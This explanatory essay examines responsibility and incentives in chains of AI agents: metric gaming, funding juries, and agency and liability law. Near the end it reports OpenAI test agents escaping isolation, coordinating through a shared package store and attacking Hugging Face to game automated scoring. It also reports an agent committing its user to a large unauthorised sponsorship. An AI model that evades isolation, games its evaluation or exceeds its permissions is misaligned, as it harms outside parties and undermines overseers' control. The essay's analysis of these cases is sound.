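She deserves more blame for this than the student Ben might have hired to approve reports in two minutes each, because the student couldn't slow down and an engineer who chooses how many fixes to send can send fewer. But if her employer demands sixty fixes a day, she is in much the same position as the student, and the manager who set the target hasn't signed anything.

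The kernel's guidelines deal with this by making the signer show that she understands the code. Maintainers may ask her to explain it, demand extra tests or put her patches at the back of the queue, and if she can't defend a patch, they may reject it without a detailed review. The current policy also requires an AI agent that finds a bug to try to reproduce it, test the fix and state what it couldn't test. The agent must then leave the result for a person to review and send. These rules put more of the work on the person who generated the patch, although questioning her also takes maintainers' time.

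Maintainers have also started to use AI to review patches. Posch reports that the kernel now has a budget for models from Meta, and that developers run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. This will probably catch many mistakes that a tired human would miss. But if the same model helps write and review a patch, it may overlook the same mistake twice, and the signer could then cite the review as her reason for not checking the patch herself.

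### The people who never sign

Sign-offs record a patch's path from the person who submits it, through the maintainers, to Torvalds, but they don't record who originally wanted the change. Brauner put his employer's name in brackets after his own, though contributors don't have to. Neither the maker of the AI agent nor the developer of its model appears anywhere.

This matters most for copyright. A model may reproduce code from its training data that is under a licence the kernel can't accept. The signer has certified that she has the right to submit that code, but she usually can't check whether she does. The model's developer knows far more about that data but has certified nothing. Even the certificate's first option, that the change was "created in whole or in part by me", is doubtful if she typed one sentence and the model wrote the rest.

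This arrangement is practical for the kernel, because the project needs one person who will answer its emails and has no power over an AI company. It doesn't follow that the signer is most at fault, or that she should bear the whole cost if the code turns out to belong to someone else.

Ana's chain has the opposite problem, because nobody in it has to sign anything. If Chen had accepted only datasets that came with a named person's statement of how old the figures were, Dana's sales manager would have had to give the true date or lie under his own name. He might still have lied, but Chen could then have told Ben who had lied.

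## What happens when contributions are measured and paid by formula?

A maintainer has to read a patch to know whether it is good, and few people have time to read everything. Many projects and firms therefore base credit or pay on a contribution metric, something software can count, such as commits, downloads or ratings.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, software with many downloads is probably useful if nobody gains from the number, but once downloads earn money, people find ways to increase them without making anything useful.

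Suppose Ben wants to pay a bonus to the suppliers who contribute most to his reports. Every metric he might choose has a cheap trick to go with it:

| What Ben pays for | How a supplier can raise it without doing better work |
|---|---|
| Records delivered | Add duplicates and stale figures |
| Orders completed | Split one dataset into twenty small ones |
| AI agents that use the supplier's data | Register AI agents that order the data and discard it |
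| Good ratings | Buy them |

### How tea.xyz filled a registry with spam

Companies build their software on open-source packages, bundles of code that anyone can reuse, and the people who maintain these packages often earn nothing. Max Howell, who wrote the popular tool Homebrew and made no money from it, founded tea.xyz with Timothy Lewis to pay such people in a cryptocurrency. A history of the project, *what happened to tea* (2026), describes how payment worked:

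1. A maintainer added a file called tea.yaml to her package, with the address of her digital wallet.
2. tea gave the package a score, teaRank, which rose with the number of other packages that depended on it.
3. The higher the score, the more tokens she received.

The idea came from PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links to them. A package that many others depend on is probably valuable. But registering a package name is free, and anyone can declare a dependency by adding one line to a file.

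tea kept the exact formula secret. Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2025), in *Spilling the Tea*, report that it used a logarithmic scale, which makes each extra dependent worth less than the last. This doesn't help much if a spammer can register many packages. Suppose the score were simply the base-10 logarithm of the number of dependents. One package with 99 empty dependents would score about 2. If all 100 packages were registered and listed one another, each would score about 2, for a total of 200 from the same number of uploads. tea did limit how much influence a package could pass to its own dependencies, and it watched for sudden growth in the number of dependents, but the spam came anyway.

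In February 2024, tea opened a trial in which people earned points that would become tokens at launch. Some people tried to add their own tea.yaml files to other people's projects. Others published packages in bulk on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. By March 2025, 50,953 npm packages had registered with tea, and Wyss and colleagues classed 98.6% of them as likely spam. They estimated that there were up to 207,101 spam packages from 5,442 accounts, including packages that existed only to raise other packages' scores.

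Their filter flagged a package if it dated from 2024 or later, had at most 350 downloads a week, and either contained a tea.yaml file or depended on other flagged packages. An honest beginner who registered her first package with tea would meet these criteria, so the count probably includes a few such packages. It is unlikely to include many, because only 2.68% of the flagged packages had a file layout that no other package shared, compared with 73.64% of those that looked legitimate.

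According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*, Amazon's researchers switched on a new detection rule on 24 October 2025 and had flagged thousands of packages by 7 November and over 150,000 by 12 November. They looked for tea.yaml files, copied or minimal code, predictable names and packages that depended on one another in circles.

According to Burckhardt (2025) in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*, the npm spam packages contained a script that published new packages in an endless loop, but it ran only if somebody started it by hand. Installing a package did not start it, so it is misleading to call the packages self-replicating, as Amazon did, or a worm, as some news reports did. The spam came from about a dozen accounts, which had published more than 10,000 packages each on average.

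Nobody could trade the tokens yet, so the spammers were working for points of uncertain value, but the hope of payment was enough to attract them. During an earlier wave, one publisher had told the security company Sonatype that the attempt hadn't gone well and that they had stopped.

npm has since removed the packages that Amazon identified. tea suspended rewards for the affected period and promised new rules against spam. When its token finally launched in June 2026, the price fell 75% in the first hour of official trading. The spam probably wasn't the main reason, because everyone who had bought tokens in an earlier sale could sell at once and few people were buying. But npm and other registries had to store, scan and remove hundreds of thousands of useless packages for a scheme they had never joined.

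### Buying stars

GitHub users can give a project a star, which works as a bookmark and a public endorsement. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identified 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns, involving about 301,000 accounts. According to index.vn's summary of the study, by mid-2024 such campaigns were linked to 16.66% of projects with at least 50 stars.

Saxena (2026), in *Inside GitHub's Fake Star Economy*, found GitHub stars on sale for $0.03 to $0.85 each. Some investors use stars to find promising start-ups, and the median start-up has 2,850 stars when it raises its first large investment. Buying that many would cost about $86 to $2,423, which is very little if it attracts an investor.

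Fake stars helped promote a project for less than two months, so they are most useful for influencing someone who looks once and then decides. An investor who checked again six months later, or asked who was using the software, would be harder to fool.

Wyss and colleagues suggest comparing a package's dependents with its downloads and stars to spot spam. This would catch careless spammers, but each added metric deters a careful spammer only by the cost of faking it. If a package needs twenty stars to look genuine, buying them could cost as little as 60 cents.

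### Ranking staff by how much AI they use

In early 2026 some technology companies began to treat heavy use of AI as a sign of a good employee. They measured it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes (unrelated to tea's cryptocurrency). *What is Tokenmaxxing* (Mousicos, 2026) describes how employees then used as much AI as possible to impress managers and colleagues. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use.

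Companies then began to cut back as the bills arrived. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard of AI use, and Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting what staff could use. *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (Landymore, 2026) describes one employee's spending over 28 days, before Microsoft cracked down.

Tokens are an especially poor metric because they measure a cost. If Ben paid Chen by the token, Chen would earn less for an AI agent that found the right figures at once than for one that searched all night. Counting what the AI writes would be little better. Vincent Gusdorf of the ratings agency Moody's told O'Brien: "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI."

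This evidence is weaker than the evidence on spam packages. O'Brien reports that costs rose without a similar rise in productivity, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the extra use was for show. People also waste money while learning a new tool, and the Microsoft employee may have produced something worth $28,000. A spending limit controls the bill, but a manager can't use it to judge whose work is good.

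### Deep Funding

Deep Funding is meant to keep human judgement without asking people to judge everything. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed it as a way to pay for the open-source software that Ethereum needs. According to Owocki (2026), in *Deep Funding*, organisers map which projects depend on which, AI models propose how to divide the credit at each link, and a human jury checks a random sample. The models that best match the jury then determine how the money is divided. The pilot set aside $170,000 for software projects, $40,000 for the models closest to the jury and $40,000 for other interesting models.

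At each link, someone has to decide how much of a project's value is its own work, which the scheme calls its originality. The rest of the money goes to whatever the project depends on. For Ana's report, the result might be:

| Who | Originality | Keeps | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's firm | 60% | $600 | $400 |
| Chen's firm | 40% | $160 | $240 |
| Dana's firm | 75% | $180 | $60 |
| The freelancer | 100% | $60 | $0 |

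This is much easier than calculating Shapley values, because nobody has to imagine the report without Chen or compare the freelancer with Ben. A juror who knows Dana's business can judge Dana's link and ignore the others.

The drawback is that errors multiply. If jurors set the originality of all three firms ten percentage points too high, the freelancer gets $22.50 (30% × 50% × 15% of $1,000) instead of $60. People far down a chain can therefore lose the most from a small bias at each link.

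### How far did the jurors agree?

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors cast 611 votes in the pilot. In each vote, a juror compared two projects and said which was more valuable and by how much. An analysis of the votes included pairs that exactly two jurors had judged, where random choices would agree half the time. The two jurors picked the same winner in 63% of 60 pairs of core Ethereum projects, and in 89% of 28 pairs of the more varied packages that those projects depend on.

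The 63% matters more, because the first and largest division of the money is between the core projects. Jurors spent a median of 2.8 minutes on each core pair, and extra time didn't seem to help much, since those who took longer rarely reached a very different answer.

Jurors were also bad at estimating how much more valuable one project was than another. Allan Niemerg, who built a later voting app for the scheme, analysed a slightly different set of the pilot's votes in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. The median juror called the better project 5 times as valuable, but the values that best fitted all the votes had a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, the main language for Ethereum programs, 999 times as valuable as the coding tool Remix. Combined with the other votes, this gave Solidity about a quarter of the money, and the app had no way to warn the juror of this effect.

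### Betting on the jury

In the original contest, a contestant could submit many different models and collect a prize for whichever happened to be accurate, a weakness that resembles a Sybil attack. *Deep Funding* (Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta) therefore proposes a prediction market, in which every guess costs money.

Each project has a token that will pay out one cent for each percentage point the jury gives the project. If a project's token costs 3 cents and a trader expects the jury to give the project 5%, she buys. If she is right, she makes 2 cents on each token. Her purchases also raise the price, and the final prices determine how much funding each project gets.

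A trial of this market in late 2025 attracted more than $10,000 in bets. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a 2026 update by the organisers, reports that five of the ten model builders who received money to trade with made a profit and three made a small loss. The next round had $350,000 to divide among 98 projects and the packages they depend on. By the time of the update, the round had gathered about 500 judgements from 50 people but only $1,500 in trades, and the organisers had not yet settled the market.

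They argue that cheating makes the market stronger, because other traders can profit by betting against a project that buys its own tokens to raise its share. That works only if enough traders are watching, and the market has just $1,500 in trades to guide the division of a $350,000 fund. Suppose a project raised its share from 1% to 2% by buying $500 of its own tokens. It would gain $3,500 in funding and could lose at most $500 on the tokens, so manipulation is a serious risk. The real safeguard is still the human jury, which can overrule the market if it suspects manipulation, under the published rules of Gitcoin, the funding platform that hosts the round.

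### Do the models learn value or learn the jury?

Traders make money by predicting the jury's decisions, so a trader who knows that jurors overrate a project will overrate it too. Yeung and colleagues would keep the jurors' identities secret, so that traders can't exploit their biases and have to estimate the project's real value. Secrecy may hide one juror's fondness for a particular tool, but it can't hide preferences that most Ethereum developers share, and traders can study votes from earlier rounds.

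The contestants' own accounts suggest that they do this. In the forum thread *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one contestant describes repeatedly raising the top projects' share because the score improved each time. Solidity's share had reached 37%, and the contestant planned to raise it further. Another produced 22 versions, adjusting the scores towards what jurors seemed to expect, and reached the top five. A third had an AI agent make the final changes after reading the public leaderboard. A fourth matched the published jury data with an error of about 0.00000000016, which the contestant attributed to rounding.

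These methods are sensible ways to win a contest in predicting a jury's decisions, but none of them requires knowing what Ethereum would lose without a given package. They also gave very different answers. One contestant's model gave Solidity 4% of the total and another gave it 37%, a difference of more than $115,000 in a $350,000 fund.

The jury may be learning from the models too. Niemerg's app shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project and an AI model's suggested answer. The suggestions start from an existing set of weights, and the model is instructed to depart from those weights less than 10% of the time. Jurors liked the summaries, and a suggested ratio may stop them from writing 999. But if they follow the suggestions, their votes partly repeat the weights they are supposed to check. Hiding the suggestions from half the jurors would show how large this effect is.

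David Gasquez, whose weights those suggestions use, objects in *Deep Funding* that nobody tests how good the weights are after the process sets them. A test would need evidence from outside the jury. For example, engineers could try to replace a few packages and record how long it takes. If the models' weights predicted those times better than download counts did, they would contain some information about value. So far there is good evidence only that models can learn to predict the jury's judgments.

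That may still be better than teaRank, since a juror who opens an empty package can see that it is empty. Finding jurors is the harder problem. Niemerg's app had wide publicity, including a repost from Buterin, but only about 20 people completed the process. Niemerg recommends that every project supply a juror before it can receive money. This would bring in people who know the software, but they would also be judging their competitors.

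### How large must a penalty be?

Whatever the formula, somebody will submit fake work if it pays. Suppose a fake contribution earns $10 and costs $0.10 to make, and auditors catch 5% of fakes. A cheat whom they catch loses the $10 and pays a penalty, P. The expected profit on each fake is:

0.95 × $10 − $0.10 − 0.05 × P = $9.40 − 0.05 × P

This falls to zero when P is $9.40 ÷ 0.05 = $188. The penalty must therefore exceed $188, almost nineteen times the reward. Catching more fakes makes a much smaller penalty sufficient:

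| Share of fakes caught | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $980 |
| 5% | $188 |
| 20% | $39.50 |
| 50% | $9.80 |
| 99% | $0 |

A penalty deters a cheat only if he has to pay it. If his account holds no money and a new one is free, he can abandon the old account and open another. P is then zero in practice. He makes $9.40 on an average fake, and faking stays profitable until auditors catch 99% of fakes. Howell's plan to cut the rewards of tea's spammers had this weakness, because they would have lost nothing else.

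If accounts are free, a cheat can evade a rule that cancels all of an account's rewards after one offence by spreading his fakes across many accounts. His expected profit from 19 fakes is about $70 if he puts them all on one account, but about $179 if he puts each on a separate account. To stop him, opening an account would have to cost about $70, which few honest people would pay for the chance to earn $10 at a time.

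### What defences cost an honest newcomer

| Defence | Effect on a cheat | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Some fakes earn nothing | Time spent answering questions, and a risk of false accusation |
| Delayed payment | He can lose money he has already earned | She works for weeks or months without pay |
| Deposits | He can lose his own money | She needs cash before she has earned any |
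| Hidden metrics | He has to guess what pays | So does she, and she can't challenge a bad score |
| Vouching | He needs an existing member to support him | She has to know one |

Large penalties make false accusations expensive. If audits wrongly penalize 1% of honest contributions, and each penalty is $188 plus the lost $10 payment, an honest person loses an average of $1.98 per contribution, about a fifth of her pay. A right of appeal would reduce this loss but would require someone to hear the appeals.

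Delaying payment helps only if someone finds the fake contributions before the money goes out. The people behind the tea spam had been publishing packages for nearly two years when Amazon reported them, and few honest newcomers could wait that long to be paid.

Yeung and colleagues suggest that anyone who adds a project to Deep Funding should post a deposit and lose it if the project doesn't rank in the top 128. This would deter people from adding empty packages, but a student who adds a small, useful package in good faith could also lose her deposit.

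Hiding the metric is cheap for the organiser, but it did not protect tea. Spammers knew roughly what counted, and that was enough.

Vouching works if the person who vouches has something to lose. A kernel maintainer who passes on bad patches damages her own reputation, but an account that sells stars for a few cents has none to lose. Gitcoin used a more impersonal version for donors in some of its funding rounds, a minimum score on an identity check. This is fairer to people without connections, but newcomers with little online history may find it hard to pass.

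Ben could combine several of these. Suppose he pays $10 for each small batch of records, and a proper check always exposes a fake. He could check every batch from a new supplier and hold back her fees until they reach $190, after 19 batches. He could then pay for each new batch, keep the $190 as a deposit, and check one batch in twenty at random. If he ever found a fake, she would lose the deposit and any unpaid fees.

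A cheat with a new account would earn nothing, because Ben checks every early batch. An established supplier would have more than $188 to lose, so faking a batch would no longer be profitable. An honest newcomer would need no savings or connections, but she would have to wait for her first $190. Ben would have to check 19 batches for every new supplier. He should return the deposit when a supplier leaves.

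## When must a person answer in law for an agent further down the chain?

Ben's deposits and audits protect him from suppliers who cheat, but they don't help people outside the chain. Suppose Chen's AI agent orders figures for grinder sales by shop from Dana's agent, which sends the shops' private debts as well. Ben's agent includes the debts in an appendix. Ana forwards the report to some wholesalers in the new country without reading that far. One of them stops supplying a shop on credit, and the shopkeeper loses a season's trade.

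She will probably sue Dana's firm, which held her records and disclosed them. If the firm is insolvent, she will want to know whether Chen, Ben or Ana has to pay. She could show that one of them did something wrong, such as failing to check the file, which would make that person directly liable. Or she could rely on vicarious liability, which makes one person answer for another's wrong because of their relationship. Countries differ on whether disclosing her debts is a legal wrong, so we will assume that it is.

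### Acting in someone else's name

Courts developed these rules for people, so it helps to begin with a version of Ana's case in which people do all the work.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of authority. A legal agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has told him or done, that she wants him to act as he does. He has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that he is authorised, and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

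If Ana tells Ben to spend up to $300 on data in her name, she owes the seller whatever he spends within that limit. If he spends $5,000, he has no actual authority for it. But if Ana once told the seller that Ben handles all her research purchases, the seller can rely on that, and she owes the $5,000. She can then complain to Ben, who had a duty to stay within his authority.

Authority mainly determines who is bound by a contract, so it gives the shopkeeper little help. It might help her if Dana had obtained the debts by claiming to collect them for Ana, and Ana had done something to make that claim believable, but Ana has never heard of Dana.

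Ana may not be anyone's principal. A principal has a right to control what a legal agent does on her behalf, but Ana only ordered a report from an independent business. She is probably Ben's customer, unless she let him buy things or make promises in her name.

### Answering for employees

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. For this purpose, the American Law Institute counts a legal agent as an employee if the principal has the right to direct how the agent does the job, even if the principal never uses that right.

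If a clerk at Dana's firm attached the debts by mistake while filling Chen's order, the firm would have to pay, however carefully it had trained him. If he copied them to blackmail the shopkeeper, the firm would not be vicariously liable, because he was not trying to serve the firm. Lawyers call a large departure like this a frolic, and a small one, such as stopping for coffee during a delivery, a detour. Dana's sales manager removed the dates from the stale figures to deceive customers into buying the firm's data. Because he did this to make sales for the firm, he was not on a frolic, and the firm answers for him.

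The freelancer is harder to classify. If Dana's firm tells the freelancer when and how to check each record, a court might treat her as an employee, whatever her contract calls her. Uber and its drivers have also fought over whether the drivers are employees.

### Why make anyone pay without fault?

An employer who did nothing wrong can owe a lot of money under this rule, so it needs a justification. One is that the employer has control. Dana can tell her clerk to check every attachment, and the shopkeeper can't. Another is that if the firm profits from filling orders quickly, it seems fair that it also bears the losses that quick work causes.

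Another reason to hold an employer liable is that it can usually pay, or buy insurance, when a clerk can't. This reason is weak on its own, because it would also justify making any rich bystander pay.

Prevention is probably the best reason to make a firm pay for mistakes even without proof of carelessness. An outsider can seldom prove which supervisor should have noticed what, so a firm liable only for proven carelessness would avoid paying for much of the carelessness that occurs. Having to pay for every such mistake gives the firm a reason to look for cheap ways to avoid them, including some that no court would have thought to require.

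These reasons apply only partly to Ben. He profits from Dana's data, but he has no control over her staff, and his firm may be no richer than hers. He could help prevent the harm, since his software could reject a file containing columns that nobody ordered. Prevention is also a stronger reason when the logs are poor, because a shopkeeper who can't find out which firm made the mistake can't prove that any of them was careless. But if every customer had to answer for every supplier below her, Ana would be insuring the work of specialists she has never met and could not supervise.

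### Independent contractors and the exceptions

A person who hires an independent contractor generally does not answer for the contractor's wrongs, because the contractor agrees to produce a result and chooses how to do it. Ben asks Chen for sales figures and has no say in where Chen gets them, and the same is true of Chen and Dana. Under the ordinary rule, the shopkeeper can't make Chen pay for Dana's mistake or Ben pay for Chen's.

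The A2A standard makes this result more likely because it lets Ben's AI agent treat Chen's as opaque. Ben can specify what he wants but can't see or direct how Chen's agent gets it.

The rule has the awkward effect of discouraging close supervision. If Ben gave Chen's staff detailed instructions and supervised them closely, he would start to look like their employer, so he is legally safer if he keeps his distance. The exceptions partly correct this.

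One exception is careless selection: Ben can be liable if he hired a contractor whom a careful person would have known to avoid. This is liability for his own mistake, so the shopkeeper must show that a proper check would have revealed the problem. If Chen's record was spotless, Ben's failure to check it made no difference. If Ben's AI agent picks suppliers from a directory, the question is whether a careful person would have given it the rules Ben did. An instruction to take the cheapest offer from anyone would be hard to defend if the work involved data about named people.

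Another exception covers duties that a person can't delegate. She can hire someone to do the work but remains liable if they do it badly. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had serviced them carelessly about three months earlier. The driver had no reason to suspect a fault, but California's Supreme Court held her liable because keeping the brakes in working order was a duty she couldn't pass to the mechanic. Courts make similar exceptions for some work that is dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting.

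No general rule puts market research in either group, though a statute or contract can do so for particular duties. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm that processes personal data for a client and passes the work to another firm stays fully liable to the client for that firm's failures. If Ana's sales file named her customers and Chen's firm leaked it, Ben's firm would answer to Ana. But the rule applies to data that a client hands down the chain. Dana's firm gathered its data on the shops' debts for its own business, so the rule would not make Ben answer for her.

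### Subagents

A legal agent sometimes appoints another person to do part of the principal's work. Under section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's text, that person is a subagent if the legal agent had actual or apparent authority to appoint one. The appointing agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, and the subagent is also the principal's legal agent.

Suppose Ana makes Ben her legal agent for buying data and lets him appoint others. He appoints Chen's firm to negotiate on her behalf. If the firm shows Ana's price list to a competitor, she can hold Ben responsible even if he chose the firm carefully. She also has a claim against the firm, because a legal agent must not use or reveal the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

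These rights belong to Ana, so section 3.15 does not give the shopkeeper a claim against Ben. It also does not make Ana the employer of Chen's staff. In the original chain, Chen's firm is probably not a subagent, because it sold Ben figures on its own account and never agreed to act for Ana, whose name it didn't know.

English law usually gives the principal less protection, because the subagent's contract is only with the agent who appointed it unless the principal has authorised a direct contract. In *Calico Printers' Association v Barclays Bank* (1931), a textile seller asked Barclays to insure goods in Beirut. Barclays passed the job to another bank, which failed to do it, and the goods burned. The seller's claim against the second bank failed because they had no contract. Barclays was responsible for the second bank's failure, but an exclusion clause protected it from liability. Under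 English law, Ana should therefore read Ben's exclusion clauses, since he may be the only person she can sue.

### What changes when software does the work

AI agents do most of the work in Ana's actual chain, and none can be a legal agent, because none is a person. The commentary to the Restatement describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Software can't consent to act for Ana, owe her loyalty, be sued or pay damages.

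So Chen's AI agent is a downstream AI agent, not Ben's subagent, though its position in the chain is similar. Any legal relationship is between the firms. This makes some cases simpler. When Dana's AI agent sends the wrong file, Dana's firm has sent it, so nobody has to ask whether the AI agent was acting within the scope of its employment.

Contracts work similarly. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person on either side knew about it. If Ben's AI agent orders a dataset for $250, Ben's firm can't avoid paying by saying that only the software agreed. The law is less clear when software exceeds its instructions. Apparent authority would be a sensible guide, since Ben let the software deal with strangers and could have told them its limits.

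A duty of loyalty is harder to replace. Suppose the vendor that built Chen's AI agent programmed it to favor Dana's data because Dana pays a commission. A human buyer who took such a commission would break his duty to his principal unless the principal knew and agreed. Software owes nobody a duty, so the vendor can steer the purchase without having promised to be loyal. Ben would have to base a claim against Chen or the vendor on what they had promised or concealed.

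### Should a court judge the software or the people?

Many legal wrongs depend on a state of mind, which is a problem when software alone made the decision. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts judge the people who design and use AI by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce the care a person owes. Under this approach, a court hearing the shopkeeper's case would compare what Dana's firm did with what a careful data seller would have done, and would ignore whether the firm's AI agent intended anything by sending the debts.

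This works well for carelessness, which does not require knowledge, but it is less complete for wrongs that do, such as fraud. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what one side knew about trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew, mainly when he wrote the program. That works for a program with fixed rules. But a language model's developer usually has not thought about any particular transaction, so a court that looked only at what the developer knew would often find no relevant knowledge.

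Mihailis Diamantis, in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), argues that a company should answer for the algorithms it controls and benefits from, much as it answers for its employees. This would help a victim who can't find a careless human. But an employer answers only for an employee's wrongs, so a court would still need a standard for deciding when the software had behaved wrongly.

Kolt thinks agency law is useful for identifying problems with AI agents, including that they have information their users lack, exercise discretion, and may not serve their users' interests. He is more doubtful about the usual remedies. Payment, monitoring and punishment can keep a human agent honest, but they may not work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, too fast for anyone to follow. He therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible and to assign liability.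 In Ana's chain, this suggests putting the incentives on the firms, since they at least respond to having to pay.

### Tool use, joint planning and drift

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes sorting cases by how the person and the AI agent divided the planning. Each kind borrows a rule from dealings between people:

| Who planned what | Example | Borrowed rule | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|---|
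| The person controlled every step (tool use) | Someone uses a calculator | Product liability | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| The person set the goal and the AI agent chose the means (joint planning) | An AI agent arranging a trip commits its user to a large payment | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, if nothing limited such payments |
| The AI gave advice and the person acted on it (joint planning) | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | A professional's duty to question advice | The professional, or the developer if the product hid its uncertainty |
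| The AI agent replaced the goal (drift) | A companion chatbot begins to encourage self-harm unprompted | An employee's frolic | The developer |

In a real case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure commitment, though a user who knowingly gave blanket permission to pay might share the fault.

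To sort a case, a court would look at the log of the harmful step:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harm?
3. Was the step within the AI agent's permissions?
4. Did it do something risky, such as affecting an outsider, without asking for confirmation?

A case is joint planning if the steps connect to the goal but the AI agent chose a means that nobody authorised, and drift if the steps don't connect to the goal. One incident can include both. Yao treats the attack on the Matplotlib maintainer as joint planning at the point where the operator delegated the work, shifting towards drift once the software began to write the attack.

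By this test, the case of the private debts is one of joint planning. Chen's order for sales by shop led directly to Dana's AI agent choosing too many columns, which affected outsiders without anyone confirming the choice. Dana's firm, or the vendor that built its AI agent, would be liable for not restricting what the software could send.

That seems right, but the borrowed rules don't fit AI agents perfectly. A client can escape liability for a contractor partly because the victim can sue the contractor instead. Nobody can sue software, so Yao has to put the developer or deployer in its place. This protects Ana, who only used a service, but not Ben, whose firm both built and runs its AI agent.

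The frolic rule fits AI agents less well, because it covers employees who pursue their own ends, and software has none. In human cases, a frolic also frees the employer from liability, so applying the rule literally would reward a company for running AI agents that stray from their tasks. Yao avoids this by freeing only the user from liability and making the developer strictly liable for the design. But many chains have an operator between the user and the developer, and an operator who gave its AI agent careless instructions would have a strong incentive to call the result drift.

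### Firms that blame their own software

In many disputes the firm has made a mistake of its own, so nobody needs an analogy with employees or contractors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a case in which a chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. According to another page on the site, they couldn't.

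Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

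The decision does not bind other courts, but Ben would find it hard to avoid liability under its reasoning if his own AI agent misstated a figure. It doesn't settle his liability when his agent accurately repeats an error from Chen's agent, because Air Canada had no one further down the chain to blame.

California has since made the same point in a statute, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. Under its main provision, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't defend itself by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

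This removes one excuse but leaves the rest of the law in place. The shopkeeper must still prove a wrong, and Ben can still argue that he didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. As Yao points out, the statute does not divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

The scope of the word "used" is also unclear. Ben used his own AI agent, but the courts will have to decide whether he also used Dana's by buying from a firm that bought from hers. The answer may matter less than it seems, because Ben's best defence is that he took reasonable care in choosing and checking his supplier, and he can make that argument without mentioning anyone's autonomy.

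### The attack on Hugging Face

Two current lawsuits concern how far a company must answer for a large group of its own AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could exploit known weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

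Many of the AI agents had impossible tasks, because the test's designers had included some weaknesses that couldn't be exploited. These agents therefore looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked, rather than at stealing the answers. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

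One AI agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the message board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that began with this agent.

The AI agents were trying to get a passing score on OpenAI's own test, so even a human employee in their position might have been serving the employer's purpose, though badly, rather than acting on a frolic. Under Yao's test, the recorded steps probably connect the attack to the assigned goal, which makes it joint planning with an unauthorised means. The label hardly matters here because OpenAI was the developer, the operator and the user, and the chain of assignments never left the company.

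The two suits, both in San Francisco, rest on different laws:

| | Nonprofit's suit, 29 September 2026 | California's suit, 16 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is suing | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Attorney General Rob Bonta |
| Main claims | Unfair business practices; breaking the state's computer crime law | Unfair business practices, including misleading the public; public nuisance |
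| What they want | A court order against unauthorised access and unfair practices | A court order, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation |

LASST's central claim, which sounds like vicarious liability, is that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The computer crime law, however, applies to someone who *knowingly* gains access without permission. AB 316 can't establish that knowledge, because it only stops OpenAI from saying that the AI acted alone. LASST therefore also alleges that employees or officers caused the access, either knowingly or through wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). As evidence, it points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off safeguards against hacking and to set tasks that the AI agents couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026,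 *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

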